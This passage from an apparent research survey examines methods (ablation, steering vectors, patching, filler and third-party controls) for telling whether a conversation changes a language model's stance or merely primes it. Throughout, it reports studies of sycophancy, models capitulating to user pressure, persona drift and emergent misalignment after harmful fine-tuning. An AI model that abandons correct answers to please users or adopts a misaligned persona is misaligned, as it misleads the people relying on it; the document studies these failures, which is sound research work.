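A control with a random direction shows whether an intervention works only by disturbing the model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes one in its study of a response mode it calls derailing. The researchers ablated the derailing direction at all 80 layers, because later layers could otherwise restore it. Derailed replies fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the experiment and from 23 to 5 out of 50 in the other. Removing a random direction changed the text of 42 and 44 out of 50 replies in the two halves, but derailing persisted.

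Two studies of emergent misalignment found that ablation removed only part of the misalignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), removing a persona direction from a Qwen2.5 model trained on bad medical advice reduced misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction left them near 22%. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), ablation while the model was running removed 36.0% of the misalignment (confidence interval 16.6% to 51.9%), and the random control removed none. Because training had changed these models' weights, the experiments show how training affected behaviour and do not show how a conversation would affect it.

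*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) applies ablation to a model that answers a question and is then pressured to change its answer. Because ablation also affects the first answer, the study compares only questions that the model initially answers correctly both with and without it. Otherwise, ablation could appear to prevent capitulation by changing which questions the model got right. However, the remaining questions may be unusually easy for the model.

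As a further control, the researchers ablated a direction that had failed their validation tests. If this also changed behaviour, the intervention would probably be disturbing the model generally. They conclude that the capitulation direction is causally important where validation is strong. Their design starts with the effect of pressure and tests whether removing a direction reduces it, so it suits questions about conversation better than steering a neutral model does.

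### When an intervention uses a dormant pathway

Even a successful ablation can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how patching, which copies part of an activation from one run into another, can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

A hypothetical model has three internal numbers, and its output is twice the second plus the third. The first number rises with pressure from the user, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, although changing it would change the output. The third also rises with pressure, and it drives the output. A neutral message gives (0, 0, 0) and an output of 0, while pressure gives (4, 0, 4) and an output of 4.

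Pressure raises the projection on the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from 0 to 2.83. Copying that component from the pressured run into the neutral one changes the activation to (2, 2, 0) and raises the output to 4, as real pressure does. Removing the component from the pressured run changes the activation to (2, −2, 4) and lowers the output to 0. The projection, the patch and the ablation all suggest that pressure works through this direction, but under real pressure the model uses only the third number.

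The paper proposes splitting the direction into the part that later layers read and the part they ignore, then patching along the first part alone. Here that part is (0, 1, 0). The activation's second number is 0 in both runs, so the patch would do nothing, which would expose the illusion.

Another check is to replace the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites earlier work in which patching one direction in a model component reduced the score difference between two candidate answers by 46.7%. Patching the whole component increased the difference by 8%, so the component did not normally produce the direction's effect. Some researchers have replied that such effects can still be meaningful. They may show what a model can do, but they can't establish what happened in a particular conversation.

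### Why steering cannot identify a unique direction

The dormant pathway involves one misleading direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a more general argument, published in February, that a steering vector's effects on output cannot identify it uniquely. A researcher can observe and change activations at one layer, and the argument makes three assumptions:

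- The model's computation is smooth enough to approximate the effect of a small change as linear.
- The prompts are varied enough to bring out different levels of the trait.
- Changing the activations can affect the output at all.

Under the linear approximation, adding α times a vector *v* to an activation *h* changes the output scores *o* by

$$o(h+\alpha v) - o(h) \approx \alpha Jv$$

where *J*, the Jacobian, is a matrix of the rates at which each output score changes with each number in the activation. Now suppose there is a non-zero vector *v*₀ that later layers ignore, so that *Jv*₀ = 0. Then

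$$J(v+v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

Adding any multiple of *v*₀ to the steering vector does not change the output, so infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect.

For example, suppose later layers ignore the third coordinate of an activation. The vectors *v* = (1, 2, 0) and *v*′ = (1, 2, 5) then steer the model identically, although their cosine similarity is only 5/√150, or about 0.41. If a conversation shifts the activation by (0, 0, 1), the projection onto *v* stays the same, while the projection onto *v*′ increases by about 0.91. If the third coordinate encodes how emotional the user's wording is, a researcher using *v*′ would report substantial drift in an emotional conversation, even though that drift had no effect on the model's answers.

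The opposite error is also possible. A shift of (1, 0, 0) may affect the output, but it changes the reading by 0.45 on *v* and only 0.18 on *v*′. Both vectors would pass a steering test with the same score, so researchers can't use the test to choose between them or to establish that a direction measures accurately.

The algebra is sound, but its application to real models is less certain. The Jacobian of the later layers changes with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on the output in one context may have an effect in another. Two steering vectors are equivalent on every prompt only if the difference between them never affects the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that their proof depends on the linear approximation and that they did not directly measure which directions have no effect.

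As a substitute, they counted the directions in which activations varied noticeably over 200 prompts, and found between 57 and 139. If they took one activation per prompt, the count could not have exceeded 199, even for a model whose later layers used all 4,096 dimensions. A direction in which activations rarely vary may still affect the output, as the dormant pathway does.

Their steering experiments support a weaker form of equivalence. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, then added random vectors at right angles to the steering vectors. With ten random vectors, the trait scores differed by an average of 0.119 standard deviations in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen, below the threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. But adding a random vector of matching length moved the next-token scores 54% to 105% as far as the original steering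 had. The random vectors clearly affected later layers and changed the output considerably, without changing the measured trait much.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared vectors from two extraction methods. In Llama, the two sentiment vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but produced similar sentiment scores. They take this as striking evidence of equivalence, though the scores would also be similar if neither vector had changed sentiment much. Either way, a test that gives similar results for such different vectors can't show which one to use for readings.

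### What a difference of means still measures

Non-identifiability does not make a trait direction arbitrary, because it concerns attempts to recover a vector from its effect on output. Researchers calculate a difference of means directly from activations, and the formula gives exactly one vector once they have fixed the texts, the layer and the tokens to average. Projecting activations onto it gives a measurement that another group can repeat. New texts may also give a similar vector. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, directions calculated from separate halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.82.

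A direction can be useful for measuring a trait even if it doesn't drive the output, because the activation along it may reliably correlate with the trait even when later layers don't use it. But a direction computed as a difference of means can pick up style along with the trait, so researchers need evidence that the measurement still tracks the trait when wording, style and topic vary, which steering doesn't provide.

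Additional assumptions could narrow the choice of vector. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, a conference abstract of the same work, lists statistical independence, sparsity, validation in several environments and consistency across layers as ways to recover identifiability. However, Venkatesh and Kurapath report that the equivalence largely persisted when they changed the topic and genre of the prompts, so adding environments may not be enough.

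*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows that if a method recovers concepts only up to a linear mixture, each vector it learns may change every concept. To provide a separate steering vector for each concept, a method must leave only the order and scale of the concepts unknown.

### Clear separation and successful steering

Successful steering does not establish that a direction measures a trait well. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested the converse, whether directions that measure a trait well also steer well, for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from double spacing to imitating Marie Curie. They found no relationship between the separation of the positive and negative examples and the average trait score under steering (*r* = −0.045, *p* = 0.756).

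The result is hard to interpret because Bas and Novak describe their separation measure both as a difference in activations and as a difference in trait scores. Their other results suggest why a vector that separates text well might still steer poorly. Steering matched prompting for personality traits, averaging 90.8 to prompting's 87.9, but was much worse for public figures, averaging 51.4 to prompting's 89.1. A vector could distinguish text in the style of Marie Curie but be unable to supply the facts of her life.

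*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite result for 36 datasets. Behaviours were easier to steer when the positive and negative activations overlapped less along the difference-of-means line. Overlap depends on the spread of each group as well as the distance between their averages. Groups 10 units apart with a standard deviation of 10 overlap heavily, while groups 2 units apart with a standard deviation of 0.5 hardly overlap. Distance alone may therefore fail to predict how easily a behaviour can be steered, even when overlap does predict it.

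The two studies also measure success differently. Bas and Novak's judge scored whole responses, which often lost coherence under steering. Other researchers use answer probabilities. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), for example, defines steerability as the slope of the line relating steering strength to the model's preference for the target answer. A behaviour could score well on that measure even if steering works badly in longer responses.

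### Self-reported and actual risk-taking

Whether steering succeeds also depends on which behaviour researchers measure. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured their self-reported and actual risk-taking. They measured actual risk-taking with two games, in which the models decided how many cards to turn over or how far to inflate a balloon. The self-reports came from a personality questionnaire and one about specific risky activities.

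The researchers made steering vectors from several sources and compared them with random vectors. A vector counted as effective if its effect was more than 3.5 standard deviations above the mean of the random vectors' effects. The table shows the number of effective results across combinations of extraction method, model and test.

| Source of the vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
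|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking or personality | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

One of the methods based on descriptions follows the persona-vector recipe. The resulting vector did not reliably change how the models played, but a researcher who tested it only on questionnaires might conclude that it controlled risk-taking.

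The directions that changed behaviour were also nearly at right angles to those that changed self-report. When the researchers removed the components each vector shared with the other kind, the vectors kept 92% to 102% of their effects on average. This helps explain how a model's stated traits and its actions can diverge, as they did in the ADHD conversations.

Vectors made from game instructions seemed to be an exception, because they affected both measures. But the instructions included phrases such as "Flip as many cards as possible", so the vectors might have pushed the model towards large quantities rather than towards risk. The researchers built twelve directions for such shortcuts, including quantities, task wording and response format, and removed them from the vectors. Only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained, and it no longer exceeded the random controls at any strength they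 tried. Some of what they removed may have been a legitimate part of the instruction, since taking more risk in the card game means turning over more cards.

Vectors made from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect after the same treatment, but only 7% when the researchers used them in the other game. They drove behaviour, but their effect was too narrow for them to represent a general willingness to take risks.

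When Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector for behaviour with an opposing one for self-report, the models' reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions 69% to 89% of the time. Similarly, a conversation that made a model describe itself as bold might raise the projection on a description-based vector without making the model's choices riskier. The study tested artificial interventions on single decisions, so it does not show how often this happens in conversation.

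### Agreement with opinions and with facts

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, examines whether a direction that reduces sycophancy is specific to sycophancy. In one conversation, a user told Llama 3 8B that cats are better than dogs and asked whether it agreed. In another, the user said that dogs are better than cats and asked the same question. A model that agrees both times is probably deferring to the user. Buchan also tested pairs of true and false claims, such as that the Earth is round and that it is flat.

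The steering vector was the average activation before disagreement minus the average before agreement. Adding it reduced sycophantic agreement by 89% and agreement with correct facts by only 14%, though both rates had been above 90%. On a subset of items, the difference between the two reductions was 74.6 percentage points with this vector and 7.3 with a random direction.

The steering vector's projections on the sycophantic and factual subspaces were almost equal, with a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97. This counts against the simplest explanation for why steering affected one kind of agreement more than the other, which is that the vector lies mainly in the sycophantic subspace. The two subspaces were quite distinct, so the model represented the two kinds of agreement differently, but this did not explain the unequal effect of steering. Buchan describes such information as readable from the activations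 but not writable through them with this method.

The model's confidence may be part of the explanation. Suppose its score for "yes" exceeds its score for "no" by 3 on a question about pets and by 9 on one about the shape of the Earth. If the scores determine the answers through the usual logistic curve, the answer is "yes" about 95% and 99.99% of the time, which could look the same in 20 trials. A push that reduces both differences by 4 lowers these rates to 27% and 99.3%. The same push along the same direction can therefore have very different effects on the two answers.

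The effect also depended on how the prompt was worded. At a lower steering strength, agreement with correct facts fell by 3% when the prompt described a casual conversation between friends, but from 100% to 70% when the wording was neutral. The effect of steering can also reverse within a conversation, as it did for Gemma on the chakra questions. Buchan's results come from one model and one extraction method, and steering worked too poorly in a second model to repeat the test. They still show that a large reduction in sycophancy is not enough to identify a sycophancy direction, and that researchers also need to check that steering preserves the kinds of agreement that should stay the same.

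### Following a user's opinion through the layers

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) trace how a user's words change a model's answer. They gave three models multiple-choice science questions with and without a user's mistaken opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)", and analysed questions that the model answered correctly without the opinion but incorrectly with it.

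At the last token before the answer, they replaced the residual stream in the run with the opinion by the residual stream from the run without it, one layer at a time. This removes whatever the opinion had changed at that point. If Δ is the score of the original answer minus the score of the user's answer, the share of the original preference that the patch restores is

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

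If Δ is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after the patch, the patch has restored half of the preference.

The researchers also swapped the labels on two answers without stating an opinion, which should change the letter the model gives because the correct answer has moved. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching these runs had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model begins to retrieve its answer. When the prompt included the user's opinion instead, patching began to restore the original answer around layer 12. The opinion therefore enters the activations several layers before it biases the retrieval of the answer.

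The choice of layer therefore matters for readings. At layer 14, a direction might detect the answer the user wants before the model's own answer has formed. The researchers excluded questions on which the model resisted the user's opinion, so they did not show whether that opinion registers just as strongly in those cases. If it does, a reading at layer 14 would mainly reflect the user's position.

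The researchers traced the early signal to a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Switching these heads off removed most of the sycophantic agreement in Llama and barely affected its accuracy when the user gave no opinion. The signal was spread over more heads in the other two models.

Eight of the ten heads most important for carrying the opinion were the same as in the original test, both when the user stated the opinion in a second turn and when the user described the answer without using any of its words. The description test is good evidence of abstraction, because the heads could not have copied the answer's wording. Together with the effect of switching the heads off, it makes literal copying an unlikely explanation for this kind of agreement.

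When the user only expressed doubt and asked "Are you sure?", just four of the ten heads were the same as for stated opinions. Several of the others encoded the original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. A researcher who blocked only the route for stated opinions could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had become resistant to pressure in general. Chen and colleagues studied factual questions with a single expression of opinion or doubt, and left open whether the same heads matter in extended dialogue.

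## Experimental controls that separate a stance from priming

Interventions can show that a direction affects a model's answers, but a persuasive conversation may have moved the model along that direction only by filling its context with certain words. To rule this out, researchers need control conversations that differ from the persuasive one in only one feature.

Suppose that over ten turns about mountain walking, a user persuades a model that avoidable risks are almost never worth taking. By the end, the model argues for this view, and its activations project more strongly onto a direction for caution. The length of the conversation, its vocabulary, the model's own earlier sentences or the user's insistence could each explain the increase, so each needs its own control.

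### Filler of equal length

A long context can change a model's answers whatever it contains, so *ContextEcho* compares a real coding session with filler, which is meaningless text with the same number of characters and turns. The researchers copied the session at 12 points, asked the model in each copy a few questions about itself, and then discarded the copy so that the questions could not affect the session. They asked the same questions after the filler. A judge model scored how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

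Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session, a gap of 0.83. Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 0.93 after the session, but it scored 0.88 after filler, so its low score is not evidence of severe drift. In a larger comparison, the average gap was 0.684 against an empty context and 0.200 against filler. Most of the apparent drift from a fresh chat therefore also occurred after meaningless text.

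Filler of this kind has no topic, so any meaningful content could have produced the remaining gap. The researchers tested this by shuffling real sessions and substituting unrelated ones. Both shifted the answers about as much as the real session did, differing by less than 0.02 points. The shift seems to depend on the kind of text in the context rather than on what happened in a particular session, which suggests priming by register. The average gap also varied across five judge models, from −0.116 to +0.166.

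For the conversation about risk, a better filler would be a coherent discussion of the same length on a neutral subject, such as choosing a typeface. This would control for length and for the effect of ordinary conversation, but it would not contain the words of the stance.

### The same words from someone else

Attributing the stance to a third party keeps its words in the context but changes who holds it. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) used this control to separate sycophancy from a reasonable response to another person's opinion. They asked models to estimate probabilities in three tasks: predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether it was culturally acceptable. In one condition, the prompt gave no opinion. In two others, it attributed the belief that a certain outcome was right either to a person with a common first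 name or to the user ("I believe").

The researchers measured shifts in log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the model's stated probability. The table shows the shift at each step. Positive numbers are shifts towards the stated opinion.

| Model | From no opinion to a third party's | From a third party's opinion to the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 |
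| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 |

If GPT-4o mini started at 50%, these shifts would take it to about 58% after a third party's opinion and 60% after the user's. Most of its response was to the presence of an opinion, whoever held it. From the same starting point, Llama 3.2 3B would move to 48% after a third party's opinion and 63% after the user's, so nearly all of its response depended on the opinion being the user's. Without the third-party condition, researchers would have attributed both models' total shifts to the user.

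The third-party control may remove some sycophancy along with the priming, because Atwell and colleagues expected that mentioning only one outside opinion would hint that the user shared it. In a small test on Llama 3.2 3B, the user's extra influence persisted when the wording changed. It was 0.593 with "thinks" and 0.86 with "is pretty sure".

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) adds an internal measurement to a similar comparison. In seven models, first-person opinions produced more sycophancy than third-person ones, by 13.6% on average. First-person opinions also moved the models' internal states further from those computed without an opinion, especially in the last layers. But the last layers largely determine the next word, so their states will differ more whenever the answers differ more. The measure also captures the total distance between states, whatever its cause. A projection on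 a validated direction at an earlier layer would be better evidence of the stance.

### Quotations, stories and replayed transcripts

After a persuasive conversation, many of the words that express the stance are in the model's own replies. A control can reproduce this by having the user ask the model to copy out and proofread a columnist's articles about risk, so that the model writes the columnist's sentences without asserting them. Putting a third party's opinion in the user's message doesn't reproduce it, because the model doesn't write those words. If the model's caution reading rises as much after copying as after persuasion, having written the words is enough to explain the rise.

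A story with a first-person narrator could serve the same purpose, but the stories that Lampinen and colleagues tested on Gemma did not match their conversations in wording or number of turns. A stricter control would put the same sentences in the same places in both conditions and change only whether the model presents them as fiction. Because the fiction framing adds words, the persuasive conversation would need an introduction of equal length that does not distance the model from the claims.

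Replaying a transcript also rules out differences in context as an explanation. In a live conversation, a model that gives way early receives different messages from one that resists, whereas a replay gives every model the same text. Gemma's readings reversed in replayed conversations too, which showed that the reversal did not require the model itself to concede. *ContextEcho* gave 23 models the same session in its main comparison, so the differences in drift cannot come from differences in what the models had written.

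However, the replies in that session were not in the style of the 19 models made by other developers. One of these, Cohere's Command R7B, became slightly more assistant-like, with a gap of −0.15. In the larger collection of sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 drifted about twice as much after sessions recorded with Anthropic's Claude Code as after those recorded with OpenAI's Codex. A model may pick up a style more readily if it is similar to the model's own, but the two sets of sessions also came from different projects and people. Comparing a live conversation with a replay of another model's would show how much this similarity matters for a given stance.

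### Pressure without evidence

*BeliefScope* separates the effect of new evidence from that of pressure by testing 36 scenarios with both, only one, or neither. In one scenario, the model judges whether a patient with a respiratory illness should receive antibiotics. The new evidence is a culture that shows pathogenic bacteria, and its control is an administrative note with no new finding. The pressure comes from a clinic director who says the patient should get antibiotics today. In the control for pressure, the director only asks to hear the final decision.

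The effect of pressure is its average effect with and without the evidence, and the effect of evidence is its average effect with and without pressure. For verdicts and recommended actions, the scale runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the intervention always moved the response in the direction it favoured.

| Model and response | Effect of evidence | Effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, verdict | 0.352 | 0.116 |
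| Qwen3-8B, recommended action | −0.042 | 0.182 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, verdict | 0.201 | 0.015 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recommended action | 0.066 | −0.022 |

Qwen's verdicts followed the evidence more than the pressure, but its recommended actions followed the pressure and showed no clear response to the evidence. An experiment that recorded only verdicts or only actions would have misrepresented the model.

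The choice of control also affected the results. In an earlier version, the control message from the director asked the panel to record whichever decision the materials supported. Measured against that message, the effect of pressure on Qwen's recommended actions was −0.039, compared with 0.259 when the control message only asked to hear the decision. The earlier message hid the effect of pressure because it encouraged careful judgement, which itself changed the model's behaviour.

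An average can also conceal large movements in opposite directions. An instruction to resist pressure lowered the average effect of pressure on Gemma 3 12B's probability estimates by 9.0 points, but the size of the movements, ignoring direction, grew by 6.7 points. In some cases the estimates had started to move away from whatever the stakeholder wanted. Average internal readings also need to be checked for opposing movements that cancel out.

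The tone of a user's pressure might also prime an answer by itself. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 versions of the same challenge. After a model had answered a question, the user pushed a particular answer for three turns in fixed wording, such as "I'm actually pretty sure the answer is X". One version used only this wording. Eight preceded it with a fallacious argument, such as an appeal to authority or popularity, and four preceded it with an emotional message.

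With reasoning switched off, eight models adopted the user's answer in 15.0% of conversations with the plain version, 12.9% with the fallacies and 13.2% with the emotional messages. These figures exclude conversations where the model had already endorsed the answer at the first turn. Rhetoric and mood therefore do not explain why the models adopted the answer. Repetition of the answer could still explain it, since all 13 versions contained the answer. A version in which the user mentioned the answer as someone else's guess would address this.

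Yang and colleagues also checked whether the models had a position to abandon. On hard logic puzzles, models adopted the user's wrong answer in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve, and in 35.5% of those about puzzles they could not. A model changes its stance only if it drops an answer it knew, not if it follows a confident user on a puzzle it can't reliably solve. When two of the models reasoned at maximum effort, neither adopted a wrong answer on any logic or algebra problem. When the user's mood changed partway through a conversation, GPT-5.6 Luna withdrew 56.5% of its earlier concessions by the last turn.

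### Adding internal readings to these designs

BASIL, *BeliefScope* and the study by Yang and colleagues measure what models say, as does *ContextEcho* in its main experiments. *BeliefScope* shows with simulated data what such measurements miss. In its simulation, pressure of direction *s* moves the model's judgement *b* by γ*s*, and the expressed response *x* then moves by a further λ*s*:

$$x = b + \lambda s$$

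One simulated model has γ = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, so pressure mainly changes its judgement. Another has γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.8, so it mostly accommodates the user while judging much as before. Each model's response moves by 0.9 in total. The two models could be told apart when *b* was measured separately, but otherwise only the total could be recovered.

An activation reading could replace *b* if the direction has passed the tests described in earlier sections. Researchers would project the activation just before the answer onto the direction in each condition, using the same question each time. This is feasible for several of these designs. *BeliefScope* used models with public weights, as did BASIL for the Llama, Mistral and Phi models. *ContextEcho* also repeated its main measurement on Qwen 3 32B, one of the models for which Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis, and found drift in all 57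 sessions.

### A neutral turn and an unrelated task

A neutral turn before the measurement, such as a request to alphabetize a list of towns, helps separate a lasting change from a response to the user's last argument. But neutral turns can also affect the score. In one of *ContextEcho*'s experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.54 on the assistant scale after real sessions. Short exchanges about unit conversions, headings or numbered lists raised this to between 1.90 and 2.16, although they did not mention the model's identity. The anchor message, which combines a reminder that the model is an AI assistant with an example of a terse reply, raised it to 2.91. Every condition therefore needs the same neutral turn, and a stance that disappears after one may have been weak rather than absent.

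An effect that survives several neutral turns may still be priming. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the maximum even after the anchor was followed by 20 exchanges about coding. The anchor was about 78 tokens long and worked much like an instruction, which the model could attend to at any later turn. A persuasive conversation may also leave an instruction-like sentence in the context.

Testing the model on an unrelated task rules out shared subject matter as an explanation. After the conversation about mountain walking, a model could answer a question about climbing equipment by repeating what it had said. A question about when to release software gives it less to repeat. *ContextEcho* found that this kind of change can eliminate an apparent effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose more accurate inputs for its next tool call after its own session than after an unrelated session of equal length. The advantage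 was 0.324 when the next step was the same kind of task as the preceding text, but only 0.024 when it was not. These averages come from 7 and 10 comparisons, but they fit the researchers' explanation that the session had supplied useful information.

The drift in *ContextEcho* extended beyond coding. Among six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.61 for questions about the model's experience of coding, 0.42 for tastes in things like books and music, and 0.63 for questions about its relationship with the user or its consciousness. On plain facts, such as the capital of France, 21 of 22 models showed no gap. Copying a few phrases would not produce drift this broad. But all the affected questions prompt the model to talk about itself, so a more personal style could explain the gaps without any shared underlying position. A choice between two practical options would be a better test because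 style hardly affects it.

### Random and shuffled-label directions

A long conversation changes activations in many ways, so the projection onto almost any direction may shift. Projecting onto random directions as a control shows how large a shift to expect from a direction unrelated to the trait. This is a fairly lenient comparison, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction will usually overlap little with the ones that vary most.

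Shuffled-label directions are a stricter control. Researchers randomly reassign the labels "cautious" and "reckless" among the responses that produced the caution direction, then repeat the extraction. This rules out the possibility that the procedure would find a responsive direction in any similar set of texts, as the shuffled agreement labels did for Ministral's debates. If only 2 of 199 shuffled directions shift at least as much as the real one, the chance of a shift that large without any real connection is about (2 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 1.5%.

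*THESIS-MoE* combined this control with matched prompts. Each pair asked the same question with and without the user's belief and contained the same answer, and the agreeing option was "A" as often as "B". A direction counted only if it separated the two kinds of prompt better than a shuffled-label version. The researchers then swapped activations between the paired prompts to test whether removing or inserting the belief's effect changed the answer. These steps make it unlikely that the direction tracks the answer letter. But the prompts without the user's belief contained no opinion, so the direction might respond to anyone's opinion, not just the user's. BASIL's third-party condition would test for this.

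### A worked experiment

The following experiment combines several of the controls. All of its numbers are invented.

In the main condition, the model comes to argue in its own voice that avoidable risks are almost never worth taking. In the exposure condition, it writes the same sentences at the same points, but as quotations from a columnist whose articles it is proofreading. In the filler condition, it has an equally long conversation about typefaces. Each condition has 1,000 separately generated conversations.

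In every conversation, the user next asks the model to sort a list of towns. The user then describes a software team that can release an update now or pay for another month of testing, and asks which the team should do. Paying for more testing is the target choice. The researchers record the projection on the caution direction just before the model answers, in units of the standard deviation after filler.

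| Condition | Caution reading | Target choice |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.0 | 10% |
| Third-party exposure | 0.1 | 12% |
| Own-voice stance | 0.7 | 25% |
| Own-voice stance, with capping | held at or below 0.1 | 14% |

Compared with filler, exposure to the columnist's words alone raises the reading by 0.1 and the rate of the target choice by 2 percentage points. With 1,000 conversations per condition, the standard error of the 2-point difference is about 1.4 points, so that difference may be due to chance.

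Moving from the exposure condition to the own-voice condition raises the reading by 0.6 and the target choice by 13 points, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Conversation length, vocabulary and the presence of the sentences in the model's replies cannot explain this difference, because the exposure condition shares all three. The effect also lasted through a neutral turn and extended to a subject the conversation did not discuss, which is evidence of persistence and breadth. The effect could still come from the model playing a cautious character, but that would not rule out a stance in the functional sense.

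The researchers test the causal role by capping the projection at 0.1, the average after exposure. They apply the cap only while the model reads and answers the question about software, so the earlier transcript stays the same. The rate of the target choice falls from 25% to 14%, which removes 11 of the 13 points above the exposure rate, or about 85%. The other 2 points could be chance, or the conversation could also work through something the cap does not affect. Such remainders are common in real models. When Chen and colleagues reset ten attention heads in Mistral 7B to the activity they have when the user gives no opinion, sycophantic answers fell from 100% to 18.6%, and resetting more heads changed little.

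The cap also needs to be tested in the exposure condition. If individual readings have a standard deviation of 1 in every condition, a cap at 0.1 lowers nearly three-quarters of the own-voice readings and half of the exposure readings. Suppose the cap reduces the target choice from 25% to 14% in the own-voice condition and from 12% to 5% after exposure. The gap between the conditions would shrink only from 13 points to 9, so 7 of the 11 points lost in the own-voice condition would reflect a general reduction in cautious choices. If the exposure rate instead stayed close to 12%, the original interpretation would hold. Capping a random direction, with shifts of the same size, should leave the own-voice rate close to 25%.

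The experiment does not yet test abstraction. To test it, the researchers would add conversations that make the same case in different words and check whether those conversations produce similar readings and choices.

Other results would lead to different conclusions, even if the own-voice reading was again 0.7.

| Pattern | Readings: filler, exposure, own voice | Target choices: filler, exposure, own voice | Own voice with capping |
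|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 | 10%, 12%, 25% | 14% |
| Priming | 0.0, 0.6, 0.7 | 10%, 12%, 13% | 12% |
| Ambiguous | 0.0, 0.4, 0.7 | 10%, 18%, 25% | 23% |

In the priming pattern, quoting the columnist raises the reading almost as much as arguing for the view, and neither changes the decision about software much. The direction seems to detect talk about risk. A researcher who compared only the own-voice condition with filler would see the same rise of 0.7 as in the stance pattern.

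In the ambiguous pattern, exposure accounts for 8 of the 15 points between filler and the own-voice condition. The columnist's vocabulary may prime cautious choices on any subject, or the columnist's arguments may have persuaded the model. Persuasion is plausible because Geng and colleagues found that merely reading political texts changed models' stated positions. If the arguments did persuade the model, subtracting the effect of exposure removes part of the stance the researchers want to measure.

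The own-voice condition still adds 7 points, but capping removes only 2 of them, which could be chance. The model may have adopted a stance that acts mainly through another direction, or it may be staying consistent with its earlier sentences. More conversations would not settle this, so the researchers would need a new condition that keeps the columnist's vocabulary but removes the arguments, for example by putting the same words in a list of dictionary definitions. Vocabulary would be the better explanation for the effect of exposure if the target choice stayed at 18%, and persuasion would be if it fell to 10%. The researchers could also look for another direction that separates the own-voice and exposure conditions, and test it on new conversations.

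### What the controls leave open

None of these controls can remove the conversation from the context and keep the stance, because deleting the transcript restores the model's original behaviour. Replacing the transcript with a summary may still prime the model with the same words. For example, if the summary records that the assistant came to oppose avoidable risks, the next answer may simply follow that sentence. A summary that records only the topic, mountain walking, leaves out the arguments, and the stance will probably disappear with them.

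*ContextEcho* provides some evidence on summaries. Over 169 compactions, the average drift gap changed by −0.03 points, within the 0.08-point margin the researchers had set for a negligible change, so the drift survived the loss of much of the original text. However, the shortened context still contained material from a real coding session, and unrelated sessions had produced similar drift. Giving the summary to a fresh copy of the model would show its effect alone, but a strong effect could mean either that the summary conveyed the stance or that it acted as an instruction.

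Telling the model to disregard the conversation is not a reliable substitute for removing it. *THESIS-MoE* reports that the influence of the user's stated belief grew by 8% to 29% when three models were instructed to answer objectively.

Capping can also disturb other functions, and an intervention that spares one ability can damage another. *THESIS-MoE* compared two interventions related to capping, though not capping itself, at the model components that carried the user's influence. Subtracting a fixed amount of the sycophancy direction removed 31% to 42% of that influence but reduced scores on a mathematics test to between 65% and 75% of the original. Scaling the subtraction to each activation's projection onto that direction removed 60% to 87% of the influence and kept mathematics scores at 92% or more of the original, but general knowledge scores fell to between 80% and 86%.

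In the worked experiment, capping the caution direction might impair the model's ability to recognise risk, including the risks that would justify more testing. The fall in the target choice to 14% would then result from that impairment rather than a change in stance. The researchers could check by asking the capped model which option carries the greater risk of faults, and by giving it ordinary problems unrelated to caution.

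Restoring a model's projection onto a persona direction may also fail to restore its behaviour. *ContextEcho* steered Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis after a coding session. As the steering strength increased, the projection recovered but the judge's scores for assistant-like answers fell slightly. The axis may not drive those answers. The intervention may also have been too narrow, since it changed one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues had to cap eight layers of the same model to get a useful effect. *ContextEcho* did not check whether stronger steering made the text less fluent, which could also have lowered the scores.
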